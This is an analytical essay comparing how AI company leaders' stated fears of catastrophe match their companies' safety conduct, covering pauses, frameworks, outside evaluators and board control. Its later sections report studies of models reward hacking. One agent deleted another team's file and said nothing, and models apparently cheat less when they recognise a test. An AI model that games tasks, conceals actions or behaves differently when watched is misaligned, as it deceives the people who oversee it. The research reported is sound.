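| Altman | The same access for evaluators at OpenAI | Agreements with four outside groups |
| Altman | A slower pace, without waiting for Congress | A pause in training in September, then a new model |

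Amodei made only one unconditional promise, and he kept it. Altman promised to match it in a reply reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), and OpenAI broadly did. Altman made the bolder promise on speed. *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, although Altman repeated that pacing did not mean stopping. This was a change of position for OpenAI. In June it had argued that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and in July it had helped to word the petition whose signers said that no company could slow down alone, Axios reported.

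On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had, on its own, delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's files from theft and to improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quoted his view that six weeks is "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if necessary. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

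These steps fit the marks better than OpenAI's pause does, because Anthropic took them without having just attacked another company. Postponing its flagship also counts against what the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa predicted after Anthropic floated a global slowdown in June. He told Scientific American, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, that he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". But Anthropic may have acted because a stolen model would be a commercial disaster as well as a danger, or because the announcement made it look responsible while a new Congress was preparing to regulate it. The announcement came eleven days after the shares began trading, but the date doesn't reveal a motive, because an earlier announcement might have either reassured or alarmed buyers.

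The delay is small compared with Anthropic's recent speedup. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on well-specified tasks, and that it had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two. METR's researchers ruled out growth in computing power as the cause and thought the most likely cause was AI's help with the research. If the doubled speed continues and a six-week delay stops all progress for six weeks in a year, Anthropic would still make about 1.8 times as much progress as it did the year before (2 × 46/52). The delay probably slows progress less than this, because other research continues in the meantime.

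METR's researchers used data from mid-August to late October, and most of the acceleration they measured happened before Amodei called for pacing, so their estimate does not prove that he broke his word. It does provide a baseline for measuring a slowdown in the next assessment. METR also warned that it might be overstating the change, since the speed-up could be limited to tasks that a computer can grade.

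Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research into making later models more capable. Amodei had previously called for 60 days (Landymore 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). He acknowledged the gap and called the period experimental. Fourteen days is probably close to the longest he thinks Anthropic can wait while its rivals don't. It is therefore a rough measure of how far his worry changes the company's conduct without a law requiring a wait.

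Both companies went on releasing models. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, so its pause on releases applies to later models. By late November, OpenAI had moved from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. These releases broke no promises, because neither man had promised to stop, and a company can release in November a model it trained before September. But a pledge to go more slowly than one could is nearly impossible to check, since only the company knows how fast it could have gone. Embedded evaluators can verify Amodei's delay because it has a length and a new starting date, but Altman gave no such figure for his pace.

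On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders humanity's control. The promise is larger than anything Amodei has offered, but it doesn't constrain OpenAI until someone decides how capable is too capable. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* described Altman taking employees through three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed, and predicted that OpenAI would find it hard to pace the technology at all, let alone to get every leading developer to agree.

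### How far the two records go

Amodei has the better record on the three marks. He delayed Mythos, refused the Pentagon, postponed a training run, and supported Senate Bill 53 when it could pass. Altman made no comparable sacrifice before 2026, and his pledge to the superalignment team was either broken or nearly empty. He was more cautious in 2026, but he paused after an accident and postponed a share sale that the company's losses already made difficult. The difference supports the modest claim that a leader's worry can change some decisions.

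A mixed record is weaker evidence that a leader would act cautiously than its best items suggest. Suppose, as before, that 30 in 100 chief executives would hold back a profitable but dangerous model, and that these leaders are twice as likely as the others to make each of two sacrifices. There is then about a 63 percent chance that a leader who makes both would hold the model back. If the leader later drops a promise, which the cautious leaders do half as often as the others, the chance falls to 46 percent. The figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the acts are independent. Amodei's acts probably are not, since a reputation for caution helps Anthropic recruit and each act adds to it.

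Outsiders also know far more about OpenAI's internal affairs than about Anthropic's. Musk's lawsuit made the OpenAI founders' emails public, former directors have described their dealings with Altman, and several safety researchers left in protest. Anthropic has had no boardroom revolt and no comparable trial. Amodei may compare well with Altman partly because he has behaved better and partly because fewer people have described his conduct under oath.

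Neither man has yet faced the decision that would best distinguish a worried leader from an unworried one. That decision is whether to release a finished model with unclear test results when the company has lost its lead and rivals are already selling something as dangerous. Amodei held Mythos back while he was ahead, and Altman stopped training when his own model had just caused a scandal. Anthropic's 2023 policy would have settled part of the harder decision in advance, but Amodei has since reclaimed the power to make it himself.

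## Hassabis, Musk and the executives who play the risk down

Amodei and Altman both call AI dangerous, so comparing them cannot show whether worried chief executives behave differently from unworried ones. Answering that requires a wider group of leaders, judged by the same criteria: whether the leader has given something up for safety, kept a promise after it became a burden, and supported outside limits that were close to passing.

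### Musk's company and its safety documents

Musk is the hardest case for the claim that conduct follows belief. According to Obsolete, he has warned loudly about the risk of extinction for more than a decade. He signed the March 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then launched xAI before the six months were up. This did not break the letter's terms, because the new company had no such systems. xAI is now part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and calls itself SpaceXAI, though the old name remains on its safety documents.

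xAI (2025) published a first draft of its safety framework in February 2025. The draft applied only to future models that the company was not yet developing, and xAI promised an update within three months. The next version, which xAI (2025) dated August 20, took six. In between, the company released Grok 4. Fortune (2025) reported that the model came without a safety report, and that the Anthropic researcher Samuel Marks wondered what tests xAI had run and whether the results called for more safeguards. Marks works for a competitor, but nobody outside xAI could answer him.

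Writing a policy on time is far easier than holding back a product, so a leader who fails to do the first is unlikely to do the second. The missed deadline therefore counts more heavily against Musk than meeting it would have counted in his favour.

The August version limited how often a model could lie on an honesty test called MASK. The blog AI Lab Watch, in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, objected that a model can avoid lying on this test by dodging the question, without being honest. Grok 2 lied 63 percent of the time, answered honestly 14 percent and evaded or gave no clear answer the other 23 percent. If it had evaded a third of the questions it lied on, its lying rate would have dropped to 42 percent while its rate of honest answers stayed at 14 percent. AI Lab Watch added that an honest model can still have goals its developers did not intend.

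Legislators heavily influenced the next two rewrites. The first is dated December 30, 2025, two days before California's Senate Bill 53 took effect, and xAI wrote that it complied with that law (xAI 2025). The second, which is the current version, took effect on June 30, 2026, and takes much of its terminology from the European Union's code of practice for AI developers (xAI 2026). The company now promises to develop or release a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Its section on governance is a single paragraph, and it does not name the people who decide whether the risks are acceptable, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. The decision presumably falls to Musk or anyone he lets make it.

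In the same document, xAI describes the exact ways people might lose control of AI as "speculative and difficult to precisely specify". Lawyers may have chosen the wording, and the company does test its models for deception. But employees who apply the policy would not learn from it that Musk, their chief executive, has put the chance of annihilation at 20 percent.

### What Grok did

In 2025 Grok made claims of "white genocide", praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI apologised for the "horrific behavior". Scientific American described a subtler fault in Grok 4, which often searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions about abortion, immigration law or the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Nobody has shown that xAI intended this, but it is a mild public example of what Forethought's report on coups warned about, an AI system that favours the person who controls it.

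xAI's troubles were worse in early 2026, when users had made more than a million sexualised images with Grok. *Is safety is 'dead' at xAI?* (Ha, 2026) reported that former employees had told The Verge that staff were increasingly disillusioned by the company's disregard for safety, and that Musk was "actively" working to make Grok "more unhinged". At least eleven engineers and two co-founders announced that week that they were leaving. Musk suggested that the departures were part of a reorganisation, and some of those leaving said they were starting something new. Encode has highlighted a letter in which former OpenAI employees told investors that xAI's poor safety record posed "unpriced risks" for SpaceX's share offering.

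On December 1, 2026, New Mexico sued Musk personally, along with xAI, X and SpaceX. It alleges that Grok made sexual images of real children in New Mexico and that the defendants ignored warnings from staff, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026). No court has ruled on these allegations.

These incidents don't involve catastrophic risk, and a person can fear extinction while caring little about offensive images. But they bear on final authority because a warning about a dangerous model would also have to get from staff to the chief executive and change what the company does. If New Mexico proves its case, it will have shown that such warnings failed at Musk's company when acting on them would have meant giving up fairly little.

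### Before and after "Dario is right"

Of these executives, Musk has the best record of supporting outside limits. In August 2024 he publicly backed California's Senate Bill 1047 days before the legislature passed it, although it would have covered his own company. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time, so he may also have backed the bill because OpenAI disliked it.

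Musk later made a weaker proposal. In July, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* that Musk wanted leading companies to examine one another's models before release, with the government stepping in only as a last resort. Competitors have the skill to find faults in a model and a motive to look for them. But each company would also have a reason to be lenient, because its rivals would review its own models in turn. A reviewer who can only flag a problem also doesn't change who has final authority.

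In August Musk told the staff of Cursor, a coding company that SpaceX had just bought for $60 billion, that AI would inevitably become impossible for humans to control and that his company therefore had to build it before others did. The remarks come from a report by The Information, which relied on five anonymous insiders. Landymore (2026) cited the report in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* and called the reasoning senseless.

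Musk's reasoning is certainly incomplete as a replacement argument, because if AI escapes control no matter who builds it, racing removes no danger. He may have meant that an uncontrollable AI with good values is better than one with bad values, so it would matter who builds it first. In this account, though, he gave no reason to expect better values from his company, but he did give a commercial reason for hurrying. Pearl (2026), in *Not ‘Used to Losing’*, reported from the same source that he thought xAI had "fallen behind", unlike Tesla and SpaceX, which lead their industries.

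Four weeks later Musk wrote that Dario was right. Altman replied to the same essay by promising to let outside evaluators into OpenAI, but Musk made no commitment in his three-word post. Grech (2026) noted in *Dario Is Right* on September 17 that Musk had said nothing more in defence of pacing after President Trump rejected it. Cross (2026) reported in *Grok 4.7 Agents Score 46.3% Coding, 19.6% Legal Success* that by September 22 SpaceXAI had released Grok 4.7, a model built to work for hours at a time. The company must have trained most of that model before Musk's post, so the release did not contradict what he wrote. But SpaceXAI does not seem to have slowed down afterwards, and in November Musk was telling staff that the company was losing ground, according to Ehsan (2026) in *Elon Musk Reportedly Told Staff SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI*.

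Musk also does business with the man he agreed with. Forkast reported that SpaceXAI earned more than 95 percent of its revenue by renting out computer chips, with Anthropic paying roughly $1.25 billion a month and Google $920 million. The total from Anthropic could reach $120.5 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026). If Anthropic slowed down, it might rent fewer chips, which would hurt Musk, but Grok would have time to catch up, which would help him. He also gave up nothing by making the endorsement, so it is very weak evidence of what he would do with a dangerous model of his own. His company's July release of Grok 4.5 is better evidence. Forkast reported that it came out without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and limits, a year after Grok 4 had drawn the same complaint.

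### Hassabis inside Google

Even as a chief executive, Hassabis had less power over releases than Musk. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind had failed in a years-long attempt to win more autonomy from Google, its owner. The seven academics and advocates who reviewed companies' practices for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of its executives.

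Google has a detailed safety framework, which it has extended to cover manipulation, misaligned models and the use of models inside the company. It has found it harder to publish safety information on time. It opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but described the model's safety tests only about three weeks later, in a short document that many researchers thought lacked detail. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a commitment to openness it had made at an international summit in Seoul. Google had called the release experimental and said it was honouring its commitments.

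On the other marks, the company's record under Hassabis looks much like its competitors'. The reviewers found that Google DeepMind, like Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, weakened its earlier pledge to pause. Google opposed Senate Bill 1047. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its technology, and several employees said publicly they had resigned over the deal, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late by August, but nobody reported that Google had held it back for safety, so the delay does not count as a sacrifice for safety.

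Hassabis may have argued against some of these decisions. A worried person below the top of a company can lose such arguments in private, and outsiders then see only what the company did. His own statements have been consistent. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, listed him in a comment on the July 2026 petition's website among the leaders who had publicly supported having the ability to slow down. He endorsed Amodei's essay in September, though he thought its details needed work.

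### When the worried person leaves

By then Hassabis no longer ran the laboratory, having given up the title of chief executive on August 5, 2026, to become chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over daily operations and the Gemini models as a senior vice president. Kavukcuoglu reports to Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and Alphabet, and nobody took the chief executive title. Employees told Fortune (2026) that the change moved power back to Google's headquarters.

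Hassabis, one of the four leaders who endorsed pacing on September 12, had handed over day-to-day control of releases five weeks earlier. He may still have influence, though that is different from final authority. In a memo published by 9to5Google (2026), he told staff that it was "critical that we collectively get the next steps right", and Pichai wrote that the new role would let Hassabis concentrate on shaping the future of human-level AI.

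When a chief executive who worries about AI catastrophe leaves, the successor inherits the power to release models but may not share the worry. Kavukcuoglu's first public message in the job, which appears in Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down*, was about doubling down on Gemini, research and products, but one congratulatory post is poor evidence of what he thinks about catastrophe. Pichai's view is also unclear. According to Obsolete, he told CBS in 2023 that the downside of AI was that humanity might lose control of it, but he has not campaigned on the subject.

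In the earlier invented example, a worried leader deciding alone lets through 20 of every 100 dangerous steps and an unworried one lets through 50. If the worried leader has a 10 percent chance of leaving each year and an unworried one takes over, the chance that the worried leader is still there after five years is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. The expected number of dangerous steps let through is then about 32 per 100, up from 20, and after ten years it is nearly 40. A veto-holder who catches half of the dangerous steps the chief executive lets through would halve these numbers, whoever the chief executive is.

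The successor might instead be more worried about the risk, or the departing leader might have built habits that last, as Paul O'Neill did at Alcoa. But a board that gives a chief executive sole authority because of that person's beliefs also gives it to a successor whose beliefs are unknown. OpenAI's board nearly made such a change over a weekend in 2023, when it fired Altman.

### Zuckerberg, Mensch and the companies they run

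In 2016 an interviewer asked Mark Zuckerberg whether the fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and he answered "more hysterical". In April 2024, according to Obsolete, he said that nothing his company or others would work on in the next year came close to existential risk. The later statement is more careful because it leaves room for concern about later models, but it still plays the risk down.

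Meta nevertheless does many of the same things as its worried competitors. It has published a safety framework, which the Future of Life Institute's reviewers credited with more detail on how it identifies threats, and it pays outsiders who find flaws that bear on catastrophic risk. It pledged to pause if its models came near certain danger thresholds, but has since weakened that pledge. The reviewers criticised it for enforcing an agreement that stops a former employee from disparaging the company. Meta also fought Senate Bill 1047.

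Law is the best-supported explanation. The institute found that Meta, xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Those deadlines applied to both Zuckerberg and Musk, regardless of their views on extinction risk.

Staff are a second source of pressure. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and its director of alignment and risk, Summer Yue, were among the 1,171 employees of AI companies who signed the July 2026 petition on pacing. Their signatures show that worried people hold senior jobs under an unworried chief executive. But the petition was addressed to the American government, and we cannot tell from it whether either of them has ever stopped a release at Meta.

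Customers may also matter, since a business could refuse to buy from a company with poor safety grades. The Future of Life Institute hopes to create this kind of reputational pressure. There is little evidence that it works on Meta, because nobody has separated customers who left over safety from those who found a better or cheaper model.

Arthur Mensch, who runs the French company Mistral, fits the claim that conduct follows belief much better than Zuckerberg does. The reviewers wrote that Mistral's leadership "consistently downplays" the most serious risks and at times dismisses them. By June 2026, when they stopped collecting evidence, the company had published no full safety framework, although the European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States. But Mistral is much smaller than Meta, and it may have lacked the staff for such work as well as the desire to do it.

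### How the graders ranked them

For the July 2026 Index, the institute's reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, ranging from tests for dangerous abilities to protection for whistleblowers, and averaged the grades. Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4, a C+, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, both a C. Meta placed fourth. xAI placed seventh with 0.65, a failing grade, and Mistral came last.

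Companies whose leaders worry about the risk hold the top three places, which may count in those leaders' favor. But Musk's company ranks below Meta, and also below Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that had published no safety framework. The reviewers attributed those two companies' rankings largely to Chinese regulation, which has little to do with any chief executive's beliefs.

The changes since the previous Index are even harder to explain by the leaders' beliefs. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI ranked fourth and Meta sixth in December 2025. Within seven months, Meta had risen to fourth and xAI had fallen to seventh, though neither company had changed its leader and Musk was still the one who talked about extinction.

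Six of these companies have leaders whose public views on catastrophic risk are fairly clear. Amodei, Altman, Hassabis (who was still in charge in June) and Musk express worry, while Zuckerberg and Mensch do not. If stated worry made no difference, the two unworried leaders would be equally likely to take any of the 15 possible pairs of places in a ranking of the six. They came fourth and sixth, and only fifth and sixth would have been more favourable to the worried leaders. A result at least this favourable would therefore happen by chance 2 times in 15, or 13 percent of the time. Even fifth and sixth would happen by chance 7 percent of the time, which is above the 5 percent that researchers usually allow, so no ranking of these six companies could settle the question.

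The top three companies also differ from the others in money, staff and position. They were ahead in the race when the reviewers graded them, and a leading company can more easily do tests and paperwork than one trying to catch up, as Musk said his was. Their good grades might be due to their executives' worry about the risk or to their lead.

The reviewers have their own views on AI risk. The Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 pause letter. David Krueger, one of the seven reviewers, initiated that year's one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI, and another, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. They were not lenient with Musk, even though he signed the pause letter. The larger problem is that they partly grade belief itself. They marked Mistral down on existential safety because its leaders play the risk down, so the grading method creates some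 of the link between a leader's stated worry and the company's grade.

### How often the models cheat

The security company Gray Swan measures how models behave instead of companies' policies. For its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, it gave 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and counted how often they cheated by using a forbidden shortcut to get a good score or finish a job, which is known as reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up storage space, deleted a large file another team was using and reported nothing.

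| Company | Leader who has warned | Safety Index, July 2026 | Cheating rates, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei | 1st, C+ | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2), 14.1% (Claude Opus 5) |
| OpenAI | Altman | 2nd, C | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra), 1.1% (GPT-6.2 Sol) |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis, until August | 3rd, C | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon), 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| xAI | Musk | 7th, F | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

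All four companies have had a worried leader, and their models include both the least and the most prone to cheating of the 20. The rate also varies widely within a single company. Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as its successor, Opus 5.5, whose rate was also 4.1 percent, and Amodei was in charge throughout. OpenAI did better than Anthropic, although Amodei has the better record of acting on his warnings. That gap may be partly noise, since Faisal gives a range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Opus 5.5. The gap between Grok 4.7 and the models that cheated least is far too wide to be noise.

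Britain's AI Security Institute found that how much models cheat depends heavily on the details of their training, not just their capability, The Decoder reported. A chief executive could influence this by paying for better training, but a good research team could also do so under an indifferent chief executive. Companies also have a commercial reason to reduce cheating, whatever their chief executive fears, because customers dislike agents that fake their work. Companies also rank differently on different tests. Faisal reported that Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting hidden instructions planted by attackers.

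Models may also behave better when they suspect a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 an opportunity to cheat, and it did so in 34 percent of runs. The rate fell to 7 percent when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same sentence lowered the previous version's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. The researcher stressed that the work was quick and tentative. If it holds up, a low cheating rate on a public test could mean either that a company has trained an honest model or that its model is good at recognising tests.

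Even a perfect measure of a model's cheating would not show how its chief executive decided to release it. Two chief executives could receive the same alarming result and later publish the same low rate, one after delaying the launch for two months to fix the problem and the other because an engineer found the fix in an afternoon. To tell them apart, outsiders would need to know what each leader saw before the launch, what the safety staff advised and what the leader gave up by following that advice. Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI may eventually be able to report some of this.

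The closest thing to an experiment is the change of leadership at Google DeepMind, where Hassabis, who is known for his warnings, gave way to someone who has said much less about the risk in public. If a leader's belief matters a great deal, the laboratory's conduct should get worse as Hassabis's influence fades. But Google changed the reporting line at the same time, several of its leading researchers left, and new legal duties were coming into force, so any of these could explain a change in its next grades.

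## Leaders who say no single person should be trusted

The sixth premise is that one worried leader deciding alone is safer than the alternative, but two such leaders have publicly said what sounds like the opposite.

### What Altman and Amodei said

In June 2023 the Bloomberg journalist Emily Chang asked Altman why people should trust him with so much power. "You shouldn't," he replied. According to *Sam Altman Already Knew He was Going to Get Fired*, an article in the Indian technology outlet AIM, he added that nobody should trust one company, "and certainly not one person", with the technology. He also named a safeguard, saying "The board can fire me; I think that's important." The board did fire him five months later, but he was back within five days, and most of the directors who had fired him lost their seats.

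Even if that safeguard had worked, the power to dismiss a chief executive is a crude check on releases, because directors who think a model should wait two months will rarely fire the chief executive over it.

When Anderson Cooper asked Amodei on CBS's *60 Minutes* in November 2025 who had elected him and Altman, he said, "No one. Honestly, no one." He said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making decisions about AI, and that this was one reason he had always called for regulation (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). In February 2026 he told the podcaster Nikhil Kamath that power had become concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*). By June he was arguing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI would soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or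 companies, and that both needed checks and balances.

### An apparent dilemma

These remarks seem to undermine the speaker's own claim to sole authority. If Amodei is a reliable judge of such matters, we should accept his view that a few people should not decide, and he is one of those few. If he isn't reliable, we have no reason to let him decide.

The weak step is assuming that a leader who says "No one person should control the future of AI" is talking about his own authority over his company's next release. The statement is about how society should govern a technology, and neither man said that he should not have the last word on a particular model. Before medical licensing, a surgeon could have wanted the state to license surgeons and still kept operating. Amodei's remark can similarly be read as a request for regulation and a defence of his authority until regulation arrives.

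A chief executive could be a good judge of test results even if he is a poor judge of institutions, so a mistaken view about who should govern AI would not show that he is unfit to assess a model.

The defence of interim authority explains why no government agency has a veto yet, since only a legislature can create one, but not why the company's own directors or trustees have none. Anthropic already requires their consent when reasoning about rivals plays a major role in a decision to proceed, and it could extend that rule to every model above some level of danger without waiting for Congress. OpenAI's board could demand the same. A leader who doesn't offer this may think the directors would judge badly or be too slow. Those are serious reasons, but they are reasons for trusting the leader more than the directors, so a listener would be wrong to take the remark as modesty.

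### Why the admission raises trust

A leader who says "you shouldn't trust me" may sincerely fear having too much power, or may want more and be trying to seem harmless. The remark tends to make the speaker sound trustworthy, because we expect people who want power to hide it, but it commits the leader to nothing. It is evidence of good character only if leaders who fear having too much power say it more often than those who want more, and nobody knows whether they do.

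In February 2026 Amodei was franker about what might bias him. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made the pressure harder to bear (quoted in Rogelberg). He was disclosing a conflict of interest, and researchers have tested what happens when advisers disclose theirs.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had students guess the value of the coins in several jars. These estimators saw each jar briefly and from a distance, and earned more for accurate guesses. Other students acted as advisers, who examined the jars closely and suggested a value to the estimators. Some advisers earned more if the estimators guessed accurately. The others earned more if the estimators guessed high, and the researchers told only some estimators about this conflict of interest.

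Advisers with no conflict of interest suggested $16.48 on average, and the estimators they advised guessed $14.21. When advisers had a hidden conflict, the averages were $20.16 and $16.81. When the conflict was disclosed, they were $24.16 and $18.14. Disclosure therefore raised the suggestions by $4, but estimators discounted them by only $2.67 more than when the conflict was hidden. Estimators who knew about the conflict earned less than those who didn't, and their advisers earned more.

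The researchers suggested that advisers may exaggerate because they expect their advice to be discounted, and that they may feel entitled to exaggerate once they have warned the other person. The second explanation could apply to a chief executive who has told the world not to trust him and then feels freer to follow his own judgement, but no one has tested that. The students in the study advised strangers about coins for a few dollars and had no reputation to lose, whereas Amodei and Altman face the same critics year after year.

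*The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013), a later paper by some of the same researchers, found that people trusted advice less after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, yet felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when someone else disclosed the conflict or when people could decide in private. Journalists and safety staff who deal with a disarmingly candid chief executive might feel similar pressure.

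Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest. Disclosure reduced bias in their advice because those who knew they would have to disclose a conflict tended to turn it down. An AI company's chief executive can't easily give up the commercial pressure, but can give part of the decision to someone who isn't under it.

### Letting outsiders look

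Anthropic and OpenAI have bound themselves mostly by letting outsiders expose them, not by letting anyone stop them.

In his September essay, Amodei conceded that Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line quoted by Ball (2026) in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving staff of the evaluator METR access like that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to be independent, which rules out anyone who owns shares in the company. The six METR evaluators can publish without Anthropic's approval, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive details, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic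 Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

The public has already learned something from this access that it would not otherwise have known. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, but it considered a speed-up of more than two plausible, and METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in that version (Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Readers of only the public version would have thought the company was comfortably below two.

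Anthropic sets an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. METR published the review on November 5, sixteen weeks after that date. Its disagreement could embarrass Anthropic but could not stop the company from releasing a model.

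METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence from METR's report, to say whether its findings depended on that evidence, and to list what it could not discuss. Readers therefore know what is missing, though they can't check METR's reasoning.

The effort was also small. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

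Altman promised on September 12 that OpenAI would match Anthropic's access, but the four agreements it announced on November 16 are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, under rules that limit what they can see, to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks spent reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but judged that the terms did not meet Altman's commitment. Other safety researchers said much the same in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

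By early December Apollo was complaining in public. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion about the models.

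Apollo could complain because OpenAI had agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Because of that agreement, the dispute became public less than three weeks after the pilot was announced, so OpenAI did bind itself to some degree. But an evaluator that can publicly describe the limits on its work still can't remove them.

Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model in AI research is a weaker kind of commitment, because no outsider has power over it. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström assumed for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would come between the start of runaway self-improvement and the most dangerous kind of AI. The waits would then add 84 days in total. Amodei may lengthen them over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO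 Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), but he could also shorten them.

### Who could overrule Amodei

Anthropic's voting structure gives some outsiders real power. According to Fortune's October 2026 account of the company's filing to go public, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. On almost every other question, a single share carries 50.1 percent of the vote. The seven co-founders hold that share through their own company, and they lose control if fewer than three of them remain in that company for 90 days.

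The founders' share of the vote protects Amodei from investors whether he is careful or reckless. The founders could outvote shareholders who revolted because he held back a profitable model, or who objected because he released a dangerous one. The value of this protection therefore depends on his beliefs, which it was meant to make less important.

The Trust is a better example of self-binding, because directors it elects could dismiss Amodei. But it has the same limitation as the OpenAI board Altman pointed to in 2023. Choosing directors is a slow way to influence a release, and trustees who learn of a decision afterwards can only punish those responsible. The Trust's power has no end date, but the company's rules allow it to be amended, so its strength also depends on who must approve a change.

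### Which people stay in control

Some people who think no single person should decide might prefer to hand decisions to an AI system. On November 25, 2026, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Amodei about handing life-critical decisions to AI. Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, then publicly supported keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car.

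The distinction between technical work and governing is sound, but a release decision has elements of both. Judging whether a model is safe looks like a technical task that AI could do, while deciding how much danger the public should bear is closer to governing. A chief executive who let the company's own AI make both judgements would not be sharing authority, because the company trains that AI and the chief executive can have it retrained.

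Altman's side of the dispute also leaves a gap, because "People must remain in control" does not specify which people. A world in which one chief executive controlled a superintelligence would satisfy it, so the slogan does nothing to reduce the danger that an AI company's own leaders might seize power. Parekh (2026) noted in *AI: Pacing 2.0* that the essay Altman and Brockman published on November 30 names no government role and no means of enforcement.

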